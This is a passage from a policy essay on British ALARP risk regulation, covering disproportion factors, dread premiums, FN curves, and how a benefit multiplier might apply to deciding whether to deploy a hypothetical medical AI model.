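Less money may also be at stake than the factors suggest. Rushton had the impression that cost-benefit analysis supported perhaps one in ten of the plausible safety proposals that companies examined. He suggested, with a question mark, that the analysis had brought "some limited improvement in risk".

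### Counting caution twice

The second objection is that analysts have often already been cautious before they apply the factor. HSE wrote in 1992 that, to be cautious, some of its estimates of major accident risks might be too high by a factor of up to 10. A company that applied a factor of 10 to such an estimate could spend up to 100 times the real benefit.

HSE's checklist warns that the inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. Unless the company has used the extreme value, a cost that exceeds the limit by less than that margin is not a compelling reason to refuse the measure. In the explosion example, the company could therefore refuse with confidence only if the measure cost about £246,000, which is 30 times the £8,200 benefit rather than the nominal 10. Using the extreme value from the start gives the same limit, because the benefit becomes £24,600 and the factor of 10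 applies to that.

The value placed on preventing a death can add to the bias towards safety. HSE doubled the figure for deaths from cancer, so a factor of 10 would mean spending 20 times the ordinary value to prevent one. Goose warned against counting the bias twice or more, particularly when valuing harm to people, although his own formula deliberately counts the severity of accidents in two of its three terms.

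Lloyd's Register thought the word "gross" had been a response to poor information. It argued that better risk assessment had made the extra margin unnecessary, and that analysts could deal with the remaining uncertainty when a result fell close to the threshold. ORR kept the word but told companies to pay particular attention to uncertainty when deciding whether a disproportion is gross. If the factor partly covers uncertainty, a company that has already used pessimistic estimates has a good argument for a lower factor.

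Regulators have a better reply on costs. HSE pointed out in 1992 that it relies on industry's estimates of what a precaution will cost, and that industry may well exaggerate them. If a company reports twice the true cost, a factor of 2 only cancels the exaggeration. Companies also produce the risk figures, and Rushton cited a remark by William Ruckelshaus, a former head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, that risk data can be manipulated to support any conclusion.

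The objection is right about much existing practice. It shows that a factor means little unless the analyst also states how cautious the estimates are, but not that the factor should be 1. HSE's sliding scale assumed "cautious best estimates", which could mean either cautious estimates or best estimates. ONR is clearer for complex nuclear plants, where it wants operators to supplement their deliberately pessimistic design calculations with a probabilistic analysis that is closer to a best estimate. An operator that applies the factor to the probabilistic result adds the safety margin only once.

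## What dread and mass casualties add to the weight of a death

The road-death value used so far is the same whether someone dies in a car crash or a reactor accident. But people fear some deaths much more than others. If they would also give up more to prevent those deaths, part of a disproportion factor could reflect what the public wants. The extra weight given to preventing a dreaded death is called the dread premium.

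### Starr's factor of 1,000

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to work out the public's preferences from accident statistics. He assumed that society had found a roughly optimal balance of risk and benefit by trial and error, so the death rates people lived with would show what they found acceptable. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein summarise his two main results in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*. For the same benefit, people seemed to accept about 1,000 times more risk from a voluntary activity such as skiing than from an involuntary hazard such as food preservatives. The acceptable risk also seemed to rise with the cube of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit could be eight times as dangerous.

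A fixed benefit multiplier is much less permissive. With a multiplier of 10, doubling the lives an activity saves only doubles the deaths it may cause.

Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, repeated Starr's analysis on his own data and found that neither of his results was stable. Starr had fitted his line for involuntary risks to four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electricity and natural hazards. He had no benefit figure for natural hazards, so he had placed that point arbitrarily. Without it, the acceptable risk rose with roughly the sixth power of the benefit for involuntary activities, compared with the 1.8th power for voluntary ones. Lines with such different slopes cross, so the ratio between acceptable voluntary and involuntary risks changes with the benefit.

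The benefit figures also depended heavily on the method used. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per American, but Otway and Cohen showed that another plausible method gave only about $100. Part of the evidence for the cube came from miners' wages, which rose with the danger of the mine. When Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour as basic pay, the remaining "danger money" rose roughly in proportion to the risk, as a fixed multiplier assumes.

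Otway and Cohen agreed that choice and personal control probably affect which risks people accept, but they called any numerical ratio drawn from Starr's data speculative. HSE's limits on individual risk are ten times stricter for the public than for workers, which implies a difference far smaller than a factor of 1,000.

### How psychologists measure dread

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues surveyed 76 people from the Oregon branch of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, including members' husbands. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013 (*What makes risk acceptable?*, 2016). Both groups judged the same 30 activities and technologies, including vaccinations, skiing and nuclear power.

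Participants rated each item on nine seven-point scales:

- whether people take the risk voluntarily
- how soon the harm follows
- how well the people exposed understand the risk
- how well scientists understand it
- whether skill or care can prevent the harm
- how new the risk is
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers
- how likely a mishap is to be fatal
- how much people dread it

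The dread question was whether people had learned to live with the risk and could think about it "reasonably calmly", or felt great dread of it as a gut reaction.

Many of these ratings are correlated. In the 2013 data, people tended to give higher dread ratings to hazards they thought more likely to kill (a correlation of 0.75) and harder to control (0.70). Factor analysis, a statistical method that condenses overlapping ratings into a few underlying ones, produced two main dimensions in both studies. "Dread risk" combines gut fear with fatal and catastrophic consequences and, in later studies, with a lack of control and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. "Unknown risk" covers hazards that are new, delayed in their effects and poorly understood.

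Participants also said how many times safer each item would have to be for its risk to be acceptable, given the cost of the extra safety. A figure below 1 means the item could be riskier and still be acceptable. The ranges below cover two groups, one that had first rated the items' benefits and one that had first rated their risks.

| Item | Dread, from 1 to 7 | How many times safer it should be |
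|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 5.3 | 2.5 to 2.7 |
| Commercial aviation | 4.5 | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| Handguns | 4.4 | 1.0 to 1.1 |
| Motor vehicles | 2.6 | 4.7 to 7.9 |
| Bicycles | 1.6 | 1.1 to 1.6 |

Participants wanted a much larger safety improvement in cars than in nuclear power, and thought flying could be somewhat more dangerous. If dread determined how much safety people want, nuclear power would have needed the largest improvement in the table and cars one of the smallest. Dread and desired safety were more closely linked in earlier surveys by Slovic and colleagues, where people wanted larger risk reductions and stricter regulation for the hazards they dreaded more.

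A dread score cannot serve as a multiplier because the points on a seven-point scale do not represent fixed amounts of dread. Nuclear power's score is about twice that of motor vehicles, but this does not justify spending twice as much to prevent a death from nuclear power.

### What people would give up

In 1994 British Rail began using two values for preventing a death, partly to account for dread (Jones-Lee and Spackman, 2013, *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation*). It used the road value of £715,330 for accidents where the victim had substantial control, such as a single death on a platform. It used £2 million, 2.8 times as much, where many people were at risk with little or no control, or where the risk was already high. The multiplier came from experienced decision-makers' judgements about six considerations, including dread, lack of control and the blame that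 the railway would face.

After a fire at King's Cross station killed 31 people in 1987, London Underground wanted to know whether its safety spending should place a higher value on preventing a death than road safety spending did. Researchers thought it useless to ask passengers what they would pay to reduce their risk, because the risk was already so small. They instead asked passengers to trade one kind of death against another.

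In early 1994 the researchers ran 30 focus groups of six to eight people, all of whom used both the Underground and cars. One question compared two schemes that cost the same. The first would prevent 25 to 30 deaths in small Underground accidents over 25 years, and the second the same number in small road accidents. Of 218 people, 41% preferred the Underground scheme, 15% preferred the road scheme and 44% thought them equally good. Anyone with a preference then said how many road deaths would have to be prevented to make the schemes equally good. A person who thought preventing 30 Underground deaths was as good as preventing 60 road deaths gave each Underground death twice the weight of a road death.

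The average ratio was 1.51. In *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety*, Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995) concluded that Underground safety deserved a substantial premium, which they attributed to control, voluntariness and responsibility.

Most of that premium came from how the researchers averaged the answers. Suppose one person counts an Underground death as two road deaths and another counts a road death as two Underground deaths. Their views cancel out, but the average of their ratios, 2 and 0.5, is 1.25. Inverting the ratios gives the same average, so each kind of death appears to be worth 25% more than the other.

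The researchers later adopted a better method. They score the death each person weights more heavily as 1 and the other as a fraction of 1, then average the scores for each kind of death and divide one average by the other. In the example, this gives 0.75 ÷ 0.75, or 1. In the Underground data, it gives 1.16, which Jones-Lee and Spackman treat as effectively equal weighting. Since 2003, British road and rail safety appraisals have used the same value for a prevented death.

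Blame affects the answers more clearly. *Responsibility, scale and the valuation of rail safety* (Covey, Robinson and colleagues, 2010) reports two surveys, one face-to-face and one online, in which people gave more weight to preventing deaths caused by a failure of the rail system than deaths caused by an adult victim's irresponsible behaviour. Extra weight of this kind wouldn't depend on how frightening the technology is. It would apply to the death of a patient who follows an AI model's wrong dosing advice, but less to the death of a user who ignores its warnings.

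### Why strong fear can produce a small premium

Ratios close to 1 are surprising because many people dread dying in a fire or a train crash. People can express that dread in a questionnaire without giving anything up. When asked to trade one kind of death against another, they have to say how many people they would leave to die on the roads to prevent one death on a train, and many refuse to favour either road users or train passengers.

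HSE commissioned research to separate fear of a cause of death from beliefs about how common it is. *Valuation of health and safety benefits* (Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues, 2007) reports an experiment at the end of 2003 with 78 people in Newcastle, Norwich, Edinburgh and London. Participants first saw two unnamed causes of death, with the yearly risk of each. They chose which risk they would rather see rise by, for example, 10 in 50 million, and then said how large that increase would have to be before they switched to the other. Later they answered the same questions with the causes named. If someone accepted less extra risk once a cause was named as "train accident", the difference measured that person's dread.

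The table compares those results with earlier research by several of the same academics. In 1998 they asked 130 people in England and Wales to trade deaths from different causes against road deaths, and they asked again after the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash. In the dread column, pedestrian accidents, the least dreaded cause, have a value of 1.

| Cause | Yearly deaths per 50 million people | Dread | Value relative to a road death before the crash | Value after the crash |
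|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train accident | 40 | 3.5 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Fire in a public place | 30 | 2.8 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Fire at home | 400 | 1.3 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Car accident | 1,400 | 1.1 or 1.6 | 1 | 1 |

People dreaded train accidents two or three times as much as car accidents, but valued preventing a train death no more highly than preventing a road death. Chilton and colleagues' explanation is that people also want to spend money where the danger is greatest, and cars kill 35 times as many people as trains. They fitted a simple model to the results from before the crash:

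*value of preventing a death = a × existing risk + b × dread*

In the model, £1.27 million of the total for a train death comes from dread and £24,000 from the existing risk. For a car death, £0.57 million comes from dread and £0.84 million from the existing risk. The totals are close, at £1.29 million for the train death and £1.41 million for the car death.

This is weak evidence for the exact amounts. The researchers fitted the model to only five data points, two of them for cars, and admitted that its close fit was largely due to the small sample. The dread scores were also unstable. Under one alternative method, the dread of a car accident was 2,036 times that of a pedestrian accident, but the ratio fell to 1.03 when the researchers removed a single extreme response.

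People may also have reasoned poorly. When the causes were not named, 53 participants preferred to add danger to whichever risk was smaller, often until the two were nearly equal. Only five treated an extra 10 in 50 million as about equally bad whichever risk it was added to. Those five were right, because at such low risks the extra chance of dying is almost the same either way.

If attention to the existing risk is a mistake, an official who corrected for it would count only dread, and a train death would count about 2.2 times as much as a car death (3.54 ÷ 1.58). Chilton and colleagues recommended a single value for all the causes in the table, partly for fairness and administrative convenience. A defensible dread premium for quick accidental deaths is therefore a multiplier between 1 and about 2, depending on whether officials should accept people's final choices or only the dread that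 went into them.

### Deaths from cancer

HSE's doubled value for cancer deaths is at the top of that range. However, a death from cancer usually follows months or years of illness, unlike a death in a sudden accident.

In a companion study for HSE, researchers from the University of East Anglia, Durham and Queen Mary asked people to choose between safety programmes as citizens, not as potential victims. The programmes differed in how many deaths they prevented (10, 15, 25 or 50), how old the victims were, how long they were ill beforehand and who was to blame. Illness mattered most when it meant serious pain for three to five years. Participants also gave priority to victims under 40 and to people who had not caused their own deaths. They strongly favoured preventing rail deaths over preventing the deaths of drivers who were at fault. When the researchers used their model to remove the difference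 in blame, the weight given to preventing a rail death fell to 1.16 times that given to preventing a driver's death.

This supports giving more weight to a death that follows long suffering, but it doesn't show that the weight should be exactly 2. The withdrawn HSE circular that contained the sliding scale of factors, *HID's approach to 'as low as reasonably practicable' (ALARP) decisions*, acknowledged that there were no generally agreed weights for dreaded causes of death such as cancer. An analyst could value the illness directly, for example in quality-adjusted life years, but doubling the value of the death as well would then count the suffering twice. A doubling meant for cancer also doesn't obviously apply to a quick death that people merely fear.

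### Accidents that kill many people at once

Regulators often treat one accident that kills 50 people as worse than 50 accidents that kill one person each. They set limits with a frequency-number curve, or FN curve, which shows how often an activity is likely to kill at least a given number of people.

The chemical plant described at the start has a 1-in-100 chance each year of a leak that kills 10 people and a 1-in-1,000 chance of a fire that kills 50. Its curve is at 1 in 1,000 a year for 50 deaths. It rises to 11 in 1,000 for 10 deaths because either accident would kill at least 10.

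HSE considers the risk from a single major industrial site intolerable if the frequency of an accident that kills 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 a year. It extends this limit to other death tolls with a line of slope −1 on a logarithmic chart, so an accident ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare. The limit is 1 in 1,000 a year for 10 deaths and 1 in 100,000 for 1,000 deaths. The chemical plant exceeds the limit by a factor of 11 at 10 deaths and a factor of five at 50, so it would have to become safer or close. A risk is broadly acceptable if its frequency is 100 times lower than the limit.

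HSE based this limit on a political decision about the oil and chemical installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Investigators studied the risk to people living nearby, Parliament discussed their reports, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. Like the Sizewell B factors, the limit reflects what officials once found reasonable. HSE says the limit applies directly only to major industrial installations. It also admits that FN curves have drawbacks, but says there was little else to use.

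A slope of −1 gives no extra weight to large accidents. The limit is always 0.01 expected deaths a year, whether from a 1-in-1,000 chance of 10 deaths or a 1-in-100,000 chance of 1,000. A steeper slope adds weight. With a slope of −2 through the same starting point, the limit for 1,000 deaths would be 1 in 2 million a year, 20 times stricter, while the limit for 10 deaths would loosen to 1 in 200. A regulator that chooses the steeper line implicitly applies a multiplier of 20 to a disaster that kills 1,000 people.

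HSE's major hazards inspectors gave more weight to possible disasters when deciding whether a cost was grossly disproportionate. A regulator that used both a steep curve and a higher disproportion factor would count the size of the accident twice.

### An exponent on deaths

The same preference appears in a formula that treats the social cost of an accident with N deaths as N raised to a power:

*weight of an accident = N^α*

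If an accident that kills N people is given a weight of N^α, each death counts equally when α is 1. When α is above 1, a death counts for more if others die in the same accident, so one accident with 1,000 deaths is 1,000^(α−1) times as bad as 1,000 separate deaths. An α of 2 corresponds to a slope of −2 on the FN curve.

The table applies this to the medical AI model that prevents 150 deaths a year and has a 1-in-50 chance each year of killing 1,000 people at once, assuming the model saves patients one at a time.

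| Exponent α | Single deaths that one 1,000-death accident equals | Weight of each death | Ratio of benefit to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 501 | 0.5 | 15 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 7.5 |
| 1.1 | 1,995 | 2 | 3.8 |
| 1.2 | 3,981 | 4 | 1.9 |
| 1.5 | 31,623 | 32 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.0075 |

Small changes in the exponent greatly change the result. With an exponent of 1.2, the model still does more good than harm but fails any benefit multiplier of 2 or more, and with 1.5 it fails even a multiplier of 1. At the road-death value, one 1,000-death accident costs £2.4 billion with an exponent of 1, £9.6 billion with 1.2 and £76 billion with 1.5. A developer that applied a benefit multiplier of 10 on top of an exponent of 1.2 would in effect require benefits 40 times the expected deaths. The same exponent would have to apply to any disasters the model helps to prevent.

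Slovic and colleagues point out that such weighting leaves more people to die in small accidents, because it shifts limited safety money towards preventing large ones. With an exponent of 1.5, a regulator would let 31 people die one at a time to prevent a single expected death in a 1,000-death disaster.

The public may not want deaths in large accidents to count for more. The Underground researchers asked 222 people whether they agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in one accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents. Two-thirds disagreed and 20% agreed. When choosing between schemes that would prevent equal numbers of deaths, 46% preferred to prevent small accidents and 23% large ones. A death in a large accident was worth 0.98 times as much as one in a small accident under the original averaging method and 0.79 times as much under the improved one. If a large accident means about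 27 deaths, 0.79 implies an exponent of about 0.93 on the number of deaths.

Part of the reason was that participants doubted money could prevent large accidents, because each has an unusual and unpredictable cause. This doubt doesn't show that they cared less about the victims. They were also thinking as passengers, and Michael Spackman, who wrote a review for HSE of the literature on public concern, argued that the size of an accident may matter more to people when they think as citizens. The question concerned accidents with a few dozen deaths, so the answers are weak evidence of how people would weigh an event that could kill millions.

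Slovic and colleagues reject the exponent for a different reason. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 killed nobody immediately and was likely to cause few, if any, cancer deaths later. But it led to stricter regulation, less use of reactors worldwide and higher construction costs. No formula based on deaths could have predicted this. They argue that the accident had these effects because it served as a warning that nobody understood the technology well enough to control it.

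In a test of this idea, 21 women rated ten imaginary accidents. The suffering they expected depended on the number of deaths, but how worried they would be, and how much effort they thought should go into preventing a repeat, depended on what the accident revealed about future danger. In a second study, 78 students rated accidents that killed one or two people in each of 30 fields, such as nuclear reactors and bicycles. How serious they thought an accident was had a correlation of 0.94 with its value as a warning.

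A crash caused by a badly designed steering system reveals a danger in every car of that model. An error by a widely used AI model is similar because every copy may share the fault, whereas a bus that skids on ice reveals little about other buses. Slovic and colleagues recommend estimating the possible consequences of such an accident, with their probabilities and costs. Suppose two deaths led hospitals to switch off the medical model for a year in which it would have saved 150 patients and killed 20. The shutdown would cause a net loss of 130 lives. The analyst can multiply that loss by the probability of a shutdown and add the result to the two deaths, without an exponent.

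### Whether policy should follow fear

The case for giving weight to dread starts from the fact that public fear reflects more than ignorance of the statistics. Slovic and colleagues found that when researchers ask people to estimate yearly deaths, their answers somewhat resemble the experts'. Their ratings of "risk" differ from the experts' because they also consider the potential for catastrophe and the threat to future generations. Slovic and colleagues argue that choosing a definition of risk is a political act, and that scientists have no special insight into what society should value.

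The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 1997 that preventing certain "bad deaths" may sometimes deserve a premium, and Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues (2006) call his argument convincing. There is a reason to give more protection to people who have no control over a danger and gain nothing from it, whether or not the danger is frightening.

The case for correcting fear is that it can change when the danger does not. After a terrorist attack, people may demand much more protection than the risk warrants, while larger and more familiar dangers receive less attention. The Ladbroke Grove crash raised the relative value of preventing a rail death from 0.83 to 1.00, an increase that Chilton and colleagues attribute to the media coverage and political reaction. They suggest that more balanced reporting and more emphasis on safety improvements could also reduce dread. If AI developers'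 disproportion factors depended on public dread, a developer could lower its factor with a successful advertising campaign without making its model safer.

HSE's practice was a compromise. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) requires regulators to consider public concern as well as the risk to each person when they decide whether an activity is tolerable. But in its circular for major hazards, HSE told inspectors to consider only the possible number of deaths when they compared the cost of a particular precaution with its benefit. Wider public concern belonged in the general rules. The separation wasn't complete, since HSE also warned companies in the circular that a precaution could stop being grossly disproportionate once a serious accident elsewhere had changed public concern. Covering tanks of liquefied petroleum gas with earth was one possible example.

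Another way to include dread is to add it to the deaths. Fischhoff and two other colleagues developed an index for comparing energy technologies:

*risk = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …*

Each x measures one kind of harm, such as deaths among the public, deaths among workers, illness or dread, and each w is the weight society gives that harm. The ranking of the technologies depended heavily on the weights, which the researchers did not claim to have settled.

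Fear is better added as a separate harm than used to multiply the value of preventing a death. Anxiety harms people who are alive, and they may stay anxious even if a safeguard halves the expected deaths. If dread doubles the weight of each death, a safeguard that prevents ten deaths gets credit for another ten, even if nobody feels safer. If dread has its own term, the analyst has to show that the safeguard reduces it. A separate term also keeps fear distinct from suffering, blame and lack of control, which are better reasons for weighting a death more heavily.

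### Dread of AI

Artificial intelligence was not among the 30 items in the 1978 study, and Fox-Glassman and Weber reused the list unchanged. Different uses of AI would probably receive very different scores. Asking a chatbot for a recipe is voluntary and familiar. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon threatens many people who never chose to use it and cannot protect themselves, which would put it closer to nuclear power. A survey could ask about such uses separately, as Slovic and colleagues did when they divided nuclear power into reactor accidents, uranium mining and waste transport. The two main dimensions hardly changed in that study.

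Polls that ask whether people worry about AI cannot supply a multiplier, for the same reason that dread scores cannot. Researchers would need a version of the Underground question. They could ask people whether they would rather prevent 30 deaths caused by an AI model's medical advice or 30 caused by doctors' mistakes, then change one of the numbers until people valued both options equally. If people on average would accept 36 deaths from doctors' mistakes in place of the 30 from AI, the premium would be 1.2. Researchers should also ask a version that gives only the risks, without naming the causes, because people may still see deaths from AI as so rare that their answers hide how much they dread them. The survey would have to be repeated after any major AI accident, since a single train crash changed the value of a rail death.

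## Which benefits may be set against a harm

Giving extra weight to deaths that people fear, or to deaths that happen together, changes only the harm side of the comparison. The result also depends on which benefits may be counted against that harm. Judges and regulators devised the disproportion factor for safety measures such as pit props and blast walls, so it needs some adapting before anyone can use it to decide whether to launch a product at all.

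### From disproportion factor to benefit multiplier

Not deploying an AI model is, in a sense, a safety measure. It averts all the harm the model would cause, H, and it costs all the good the model would have done, B. The cost test says to adopt a measure unless its cost exceeds k times the harm it averts. With "not deploying" as the measure, this becomes:

*Do not deploy unless B > k × H.*

In this benefit test, k is a benefit multiplier instead of a disproportion factor. The medical AI model prevents 150 deaths a year and causes 20, so B ÷ H is 7.5. Using Locke's Sizewell B figures for k, the deployment would pass at 2 or 3 and fail at 10.

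H should be the harm that remains after the developer has taken other precautions. Oil & Gas UK, the offshore industry's trade association, explains why in its *Guidance on Risk Related Decision Making* (2014). An expensive measure may be reasonably practicable by itself but not after a cheaper one has removed part of the risk. Not deploying is usually the most expensive measure, so the developer should consider it last. In the earlier example, the £5 million safeguard prevents 4 of the 20 deaths and raises the ratio to 150 ÷ 16, or 9.4, so the model still fails at a factor of 10.

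Suppose the developer then adds the filter, which prevents 5 deaths but also prevents 12 rescues. The ratio becomes 138 ÷ 11, or 12.5, so the model passes, but the net number of lives saved falls from 134 to 127. A multiplier of 10 can therefore lead a developer to install a safeguard that loses more lives than it saves, because the model could not launch without it.

### Where the derivation strains

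British inspectors do not normally treat abandoning an activity as a precaution. HSE's 2001 principles, now archived and under review, considered businesses that could not achieve their "very essence or ethos" without a particular design. HSE said that, depending on the legal context, it could not reject such a design to stop the business and could only ask how to make the design as safe as was reasonably practicable. It expected these cases to be rare, since most businesses can achieve the same goal in several ways. On this approach, an inspector might press for a safer medical AI model but could not use the gross disproportion test to ban medical advice.

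The derivation also gives odd results at very high and very low risks. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a withdrawn guide to major chemical sites, gives the factor for an intolerable risk as "very high, or infinite", so no benefit could be enough. HSE added, however, that the gross disproportion test does not really apply there. For broadly acceptable risks, HSE assumed a factor of zero as long as the site followed good practice. A benefit multiplier of zero would let a developer launch a model that caused 20 deaths a year among 20 million users for a trivial convenience.

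A larger difficulty is that a company may count only the costs it bears itself. HSE's draft checklist in UKOPA's files excludes costs to others, such as members of the public, so the deaths of 150 patients would not count as a cost of keeping the medical model off the market. The developer's lost profit probably would, since ONR lets nuclear operators count profit lost through a safety measure. If the model earned £50 million a year, the developer would compare that with 20 deaths, valued at £48 million. The ratio would fall from 7.5 to 1.04, and the model would fail even at a factor of 2.

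A benefit multiplier needs its own definition of benefit, because nobody wrote the rule for this purpose and it would be perverse to count the developer's income but not the benefit to patients.

### Justification in radiation protection

Radiation protection has such a definition because whether a practice should exist is treated as a separate question. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) describes this step, called regulatory justification, as an assessment of whether a use of ionising radiation has an individual or societal benefit that outweighs the harm it may do to health. Deciding how much protection to provide is a different step, called optimisation, which operators in Britain carry out largely through ALARP, within legal dose limits.

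"Outweighs" implies a multiplier of 1, so the medical model would pass with 150 deaths prevented against 20 caused, and also with only 21 prevented. A nuclear operator can therefore face a factor of 10 when deciding whether to install a better valve, even though the reactor itself needed only a net benefit. Using that 10 as a benefit multiplier would apply a number from decisions about valves to the decision about whether the reactor should exist.

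A multiplier of 1 is not the only safeguard, because the dose limits and ALARP still apply after a practice is justified. The case for a larger margin is stronger in fields where no regulator enforces such precautions later.

Justification also counts benefits that ALARP leaves out, so supplying the country with electricity can help to justify a reactor. But ONR believes it has no lawful authority to weigh decarbonisation, national defence or "keeping the lights on" in its decisions, so an operator cannot avoid taking a precaution by arguing that the country needs the power.

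In March 2026 the UK government announced plans to let the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) consider national security, climate and economic growth, and to define gross disproportion in legislation. The present test requires a measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit, but the government's summary of the test swaps cost and benefit.

The decision can depend on whether the new considerations count as costs of the safety measure. Suppose a valve costs £20 million and averts £5 million of expected harm. The cost is 4 times the harm averted, so under a disproportion factor of 10 the operator must fit the valve. If fitting it also delays £40 million of climate benefits, and the operator may count them as a cost, the total cost rises to £60 million and the ratio to 12, so the operator may refuse. That result would be hard to reconcile with the government's statement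 that its definition of gross disproportion will maintain the protection of workers and the public.

To simplify justification, the taskforce behind these reforms also proposed that an installation should automatically become a justified practice once it has planning permission, has a nuclear site licence or has completed the second stage of the regulators' design assessment, according to *Unlocking the future*, a commentary by the law firm Burges Salmon. A site licence is mainly evidence that an operator can run a plant safely, and does not establish that the plant's output is worth the remaining risk. The government intends to start with an early ruling that light water reactors are justified, and to consider legislation if simpler procedures do not go far enough.

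### Savings and transferred risks

ALARP has more detailed rules on offsets. Suppose the developer of the medical model could pay doctors to check its riskiest answers. Each year, the checks would cost £40 million, prevent 4 deaths (a benefit valued at £9.6 million) and save the developer £12 million in handling complaints. HSE subtracts the £12 million from the cost, as in the railway barrier example, which leaves £28 million. That is 2.9 times the safety benefit, so at a disproportion factor of 3 the developer must hire the doctors.

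Some savings to the public, such as the avoided cost of evacuations and food bans, count as safety benefits, so the gross disproportion factor multiplies them. HSE does not require a company to count the damage an accident would do to its reputation or share price, though HSE acknowledges in its draft checklist that these often influence the decision.

A precaution can also move danger from one group to another. If a chemical company replaces a bulk tank with drums, people outside the site are safer, but the workers who change the drums face more risk. HSE told inspectors to offset the added risk against the benefit, to the extent that the company controls that risk. Oil & Gas UK gives the example of a seabed valve that protects a platform's crew but endangers the divers who install it.

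HSE used a slightly different rule where the precaution creates a new kind of hazard. Scaffold fans are projecting platforms that protect passers-by from falling objects, but scaffolders can fall while putting them up. The company must reduce both risks as far as is reasonably practicable. If the scaffolders' remaining risk is greater than the risk to passers-by, the company should not put up the fans.

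In both cases the comparison is between one risk to people and another, with no factor in favour of either group. This changes the answer for the filter that prevents 5 deaths and forfeits 12 rescues. Let H be the deaths a precaution prevents, T the deaths it leads to, and C its other costs, all in the same unit. If T counts as a cost, the rule is:

*Adopt the measure unless C + T > k × H.*

If T counts as a transferred risk, the rule is:

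*Adopt the measure unless C > k × (H − T).*

If we ignore the filter's price, the first rule requires the filter at a factor of 3, as before. Under the second rule, H − T is −7, so the developer should leave the filter out whatever the factor. The second rule is better for precautions that lead to deaths, because it keeps the bias towards safety where money is at stake without treating some people's deaths as a mere expense.

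Withdrawing the medical model after launch would prevent 20 deaths but lead to 150, so the second rule would keep it on the market at any factor. The case before launch is less clear, because HSE measures options against the present situation. The 150 patients are already going to die in that situation, so not launching transfers no risk to them. The same model might then need a ratio of 10 to enter the market but only 1 to stay there. A strict inspector could object even to the ratio of 1, because the developer does not control the patients' illnesses.

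### Reverse ALARP

Suppose the factor is 2. The developer could have refused to hire the doctors, but it hired them and a year later wants to dismiss them. The figures have not changed, so the cost test appears to allow the dismissal.

Offshore engineers call a similar argument "reverse ALARP". In Oil & Gas UK's example, a safeguard on an ageing platform has stopped working, and the operator argues that repairing it would cost grossly more than it is worth because the platform has only a few years left. Oil & Gas UK rejects this argument on the grounds that having the safeguard must be good practice, since the operator once installed it. The operator must therefore repair it unless the original reason for it has gone.

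This covers a safeguard that has lapsed, not one that a company removes to save money. HSE dealt with deliberate removal in its withdrawn circular for major hazards, where it said that relaxing controls would be exceptional but might be allowed if a substance proved far less toxic than people had thought, or if many fewer people were at risk. HSE's 2001 principles were more permissive and let a company relax its controls in changed circumstances as long as the risk remained ALARP.

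The rule is stricter than the one for new safeguards. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) may accept a nuclear plant's short remaining life as a reason not to improve it, but only if the closing date is irrevocably fixed, typically within ten years.

Oil & Gas UK's reasoning is not very convincing, because a company can install something that goes beyond good practice, as the developer did with the doctors. A better argument is that the company produces the cost and risk figures itself, and could use them to justify removing its safeguards one by one whenever money was short. But a strict ban on removing precautions gives a developer a reason not to try new ones.

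HSE's exception for new evidence therefore matters for AI models, whose risks developers may not know at launch. The developer would have a good case for dismissing the doctors if a year of records showed that they had caught no dangerous errors, but a poor one if they had merely turned out to be expensive.

### Globally at least equivalent

Under a more permissive rule, which French railway engineers call *globalement au moins équivalent*, a change is acceptable if the total risk across the system is no higher than before, even if the risk rises in some places. For example, a railway could remove staff from its platforms, adding 0.02 expected deaths a year, if new signals prevented at least as many elsewhere.

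This rule amounts to a benefit multiplier of 1 that counts only risks to people. The medical model passes easily, since it could cause 150 deaths a year without raising the total. On its own, the rule would let the developer skip the £5 million safeguard, and four people would die unnecessarily. It makes sense as a minimum requirement, with ALARP applied as well.

The rule also conflicts with the ban on reverse ALARP. If the developer dismissed the doctors and 4 more people died, the rule would let it offset those deaths by improving the model's warnings about drug interactions enough to save 4 others. Total deaths would be unchanged, but the developer would have removed a working safeguard it could have kept alongside the better warnings.

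"Globally" needs a boundary too. If a developer could count every life it saved anywhere, it could offset the harm to its model's victims by donating to a hospital. The rule on transferred risk is narrower and covers only the dangers that the precaution itself creates. Similarly, ONR does not let a nuclear site operator that argues against a precaution count the costs a neighbouring site would bear, unless the same company owns both sites. For the medical model, a reasonable boundary would be the patients whose treatment it affects.

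### Different kinds of benefit

Suppose instead that the model prevents no deaths but saves its users time worth £362 million a year, the value of 150 prevented deaths at the road-death figure. The ratio is still 7.5. Regulatory justification counts benefits to society in general, so it could accept the model. The globally-at-least-equivalent rule would reject the model because the total risk to people has gone up.

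Setting money against lives is more questionable than setting lives against lives, because the result depends on the price assigned to preventing a death. The value of a prevented fatality is a price for small changes in risk. It is a reasonable guide when the users who save time also bear the risk, but a much weaker guide to how many strangers may die so that others can save time.

The same problem arises when all the benefits are lives. If the 20 deaths and the 150 rescues are spread evenly over the same 20 million users, each user takes on a risk of 1 in a million and avoids one of 7.5 in a million. Every user's prospects improve, including those of the users who later die. If the 20 are bystanders poisoned by someone who followed the model's instructions, they gain nothing. The ratio of rescues to deaths is 7.5 in both cases, so any objection to the second case has to rest on consent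 or fairness. HSE lists an uneven distribution of risks and benefits, between groups or between generations, among the features that make people insist on stringent regulation.

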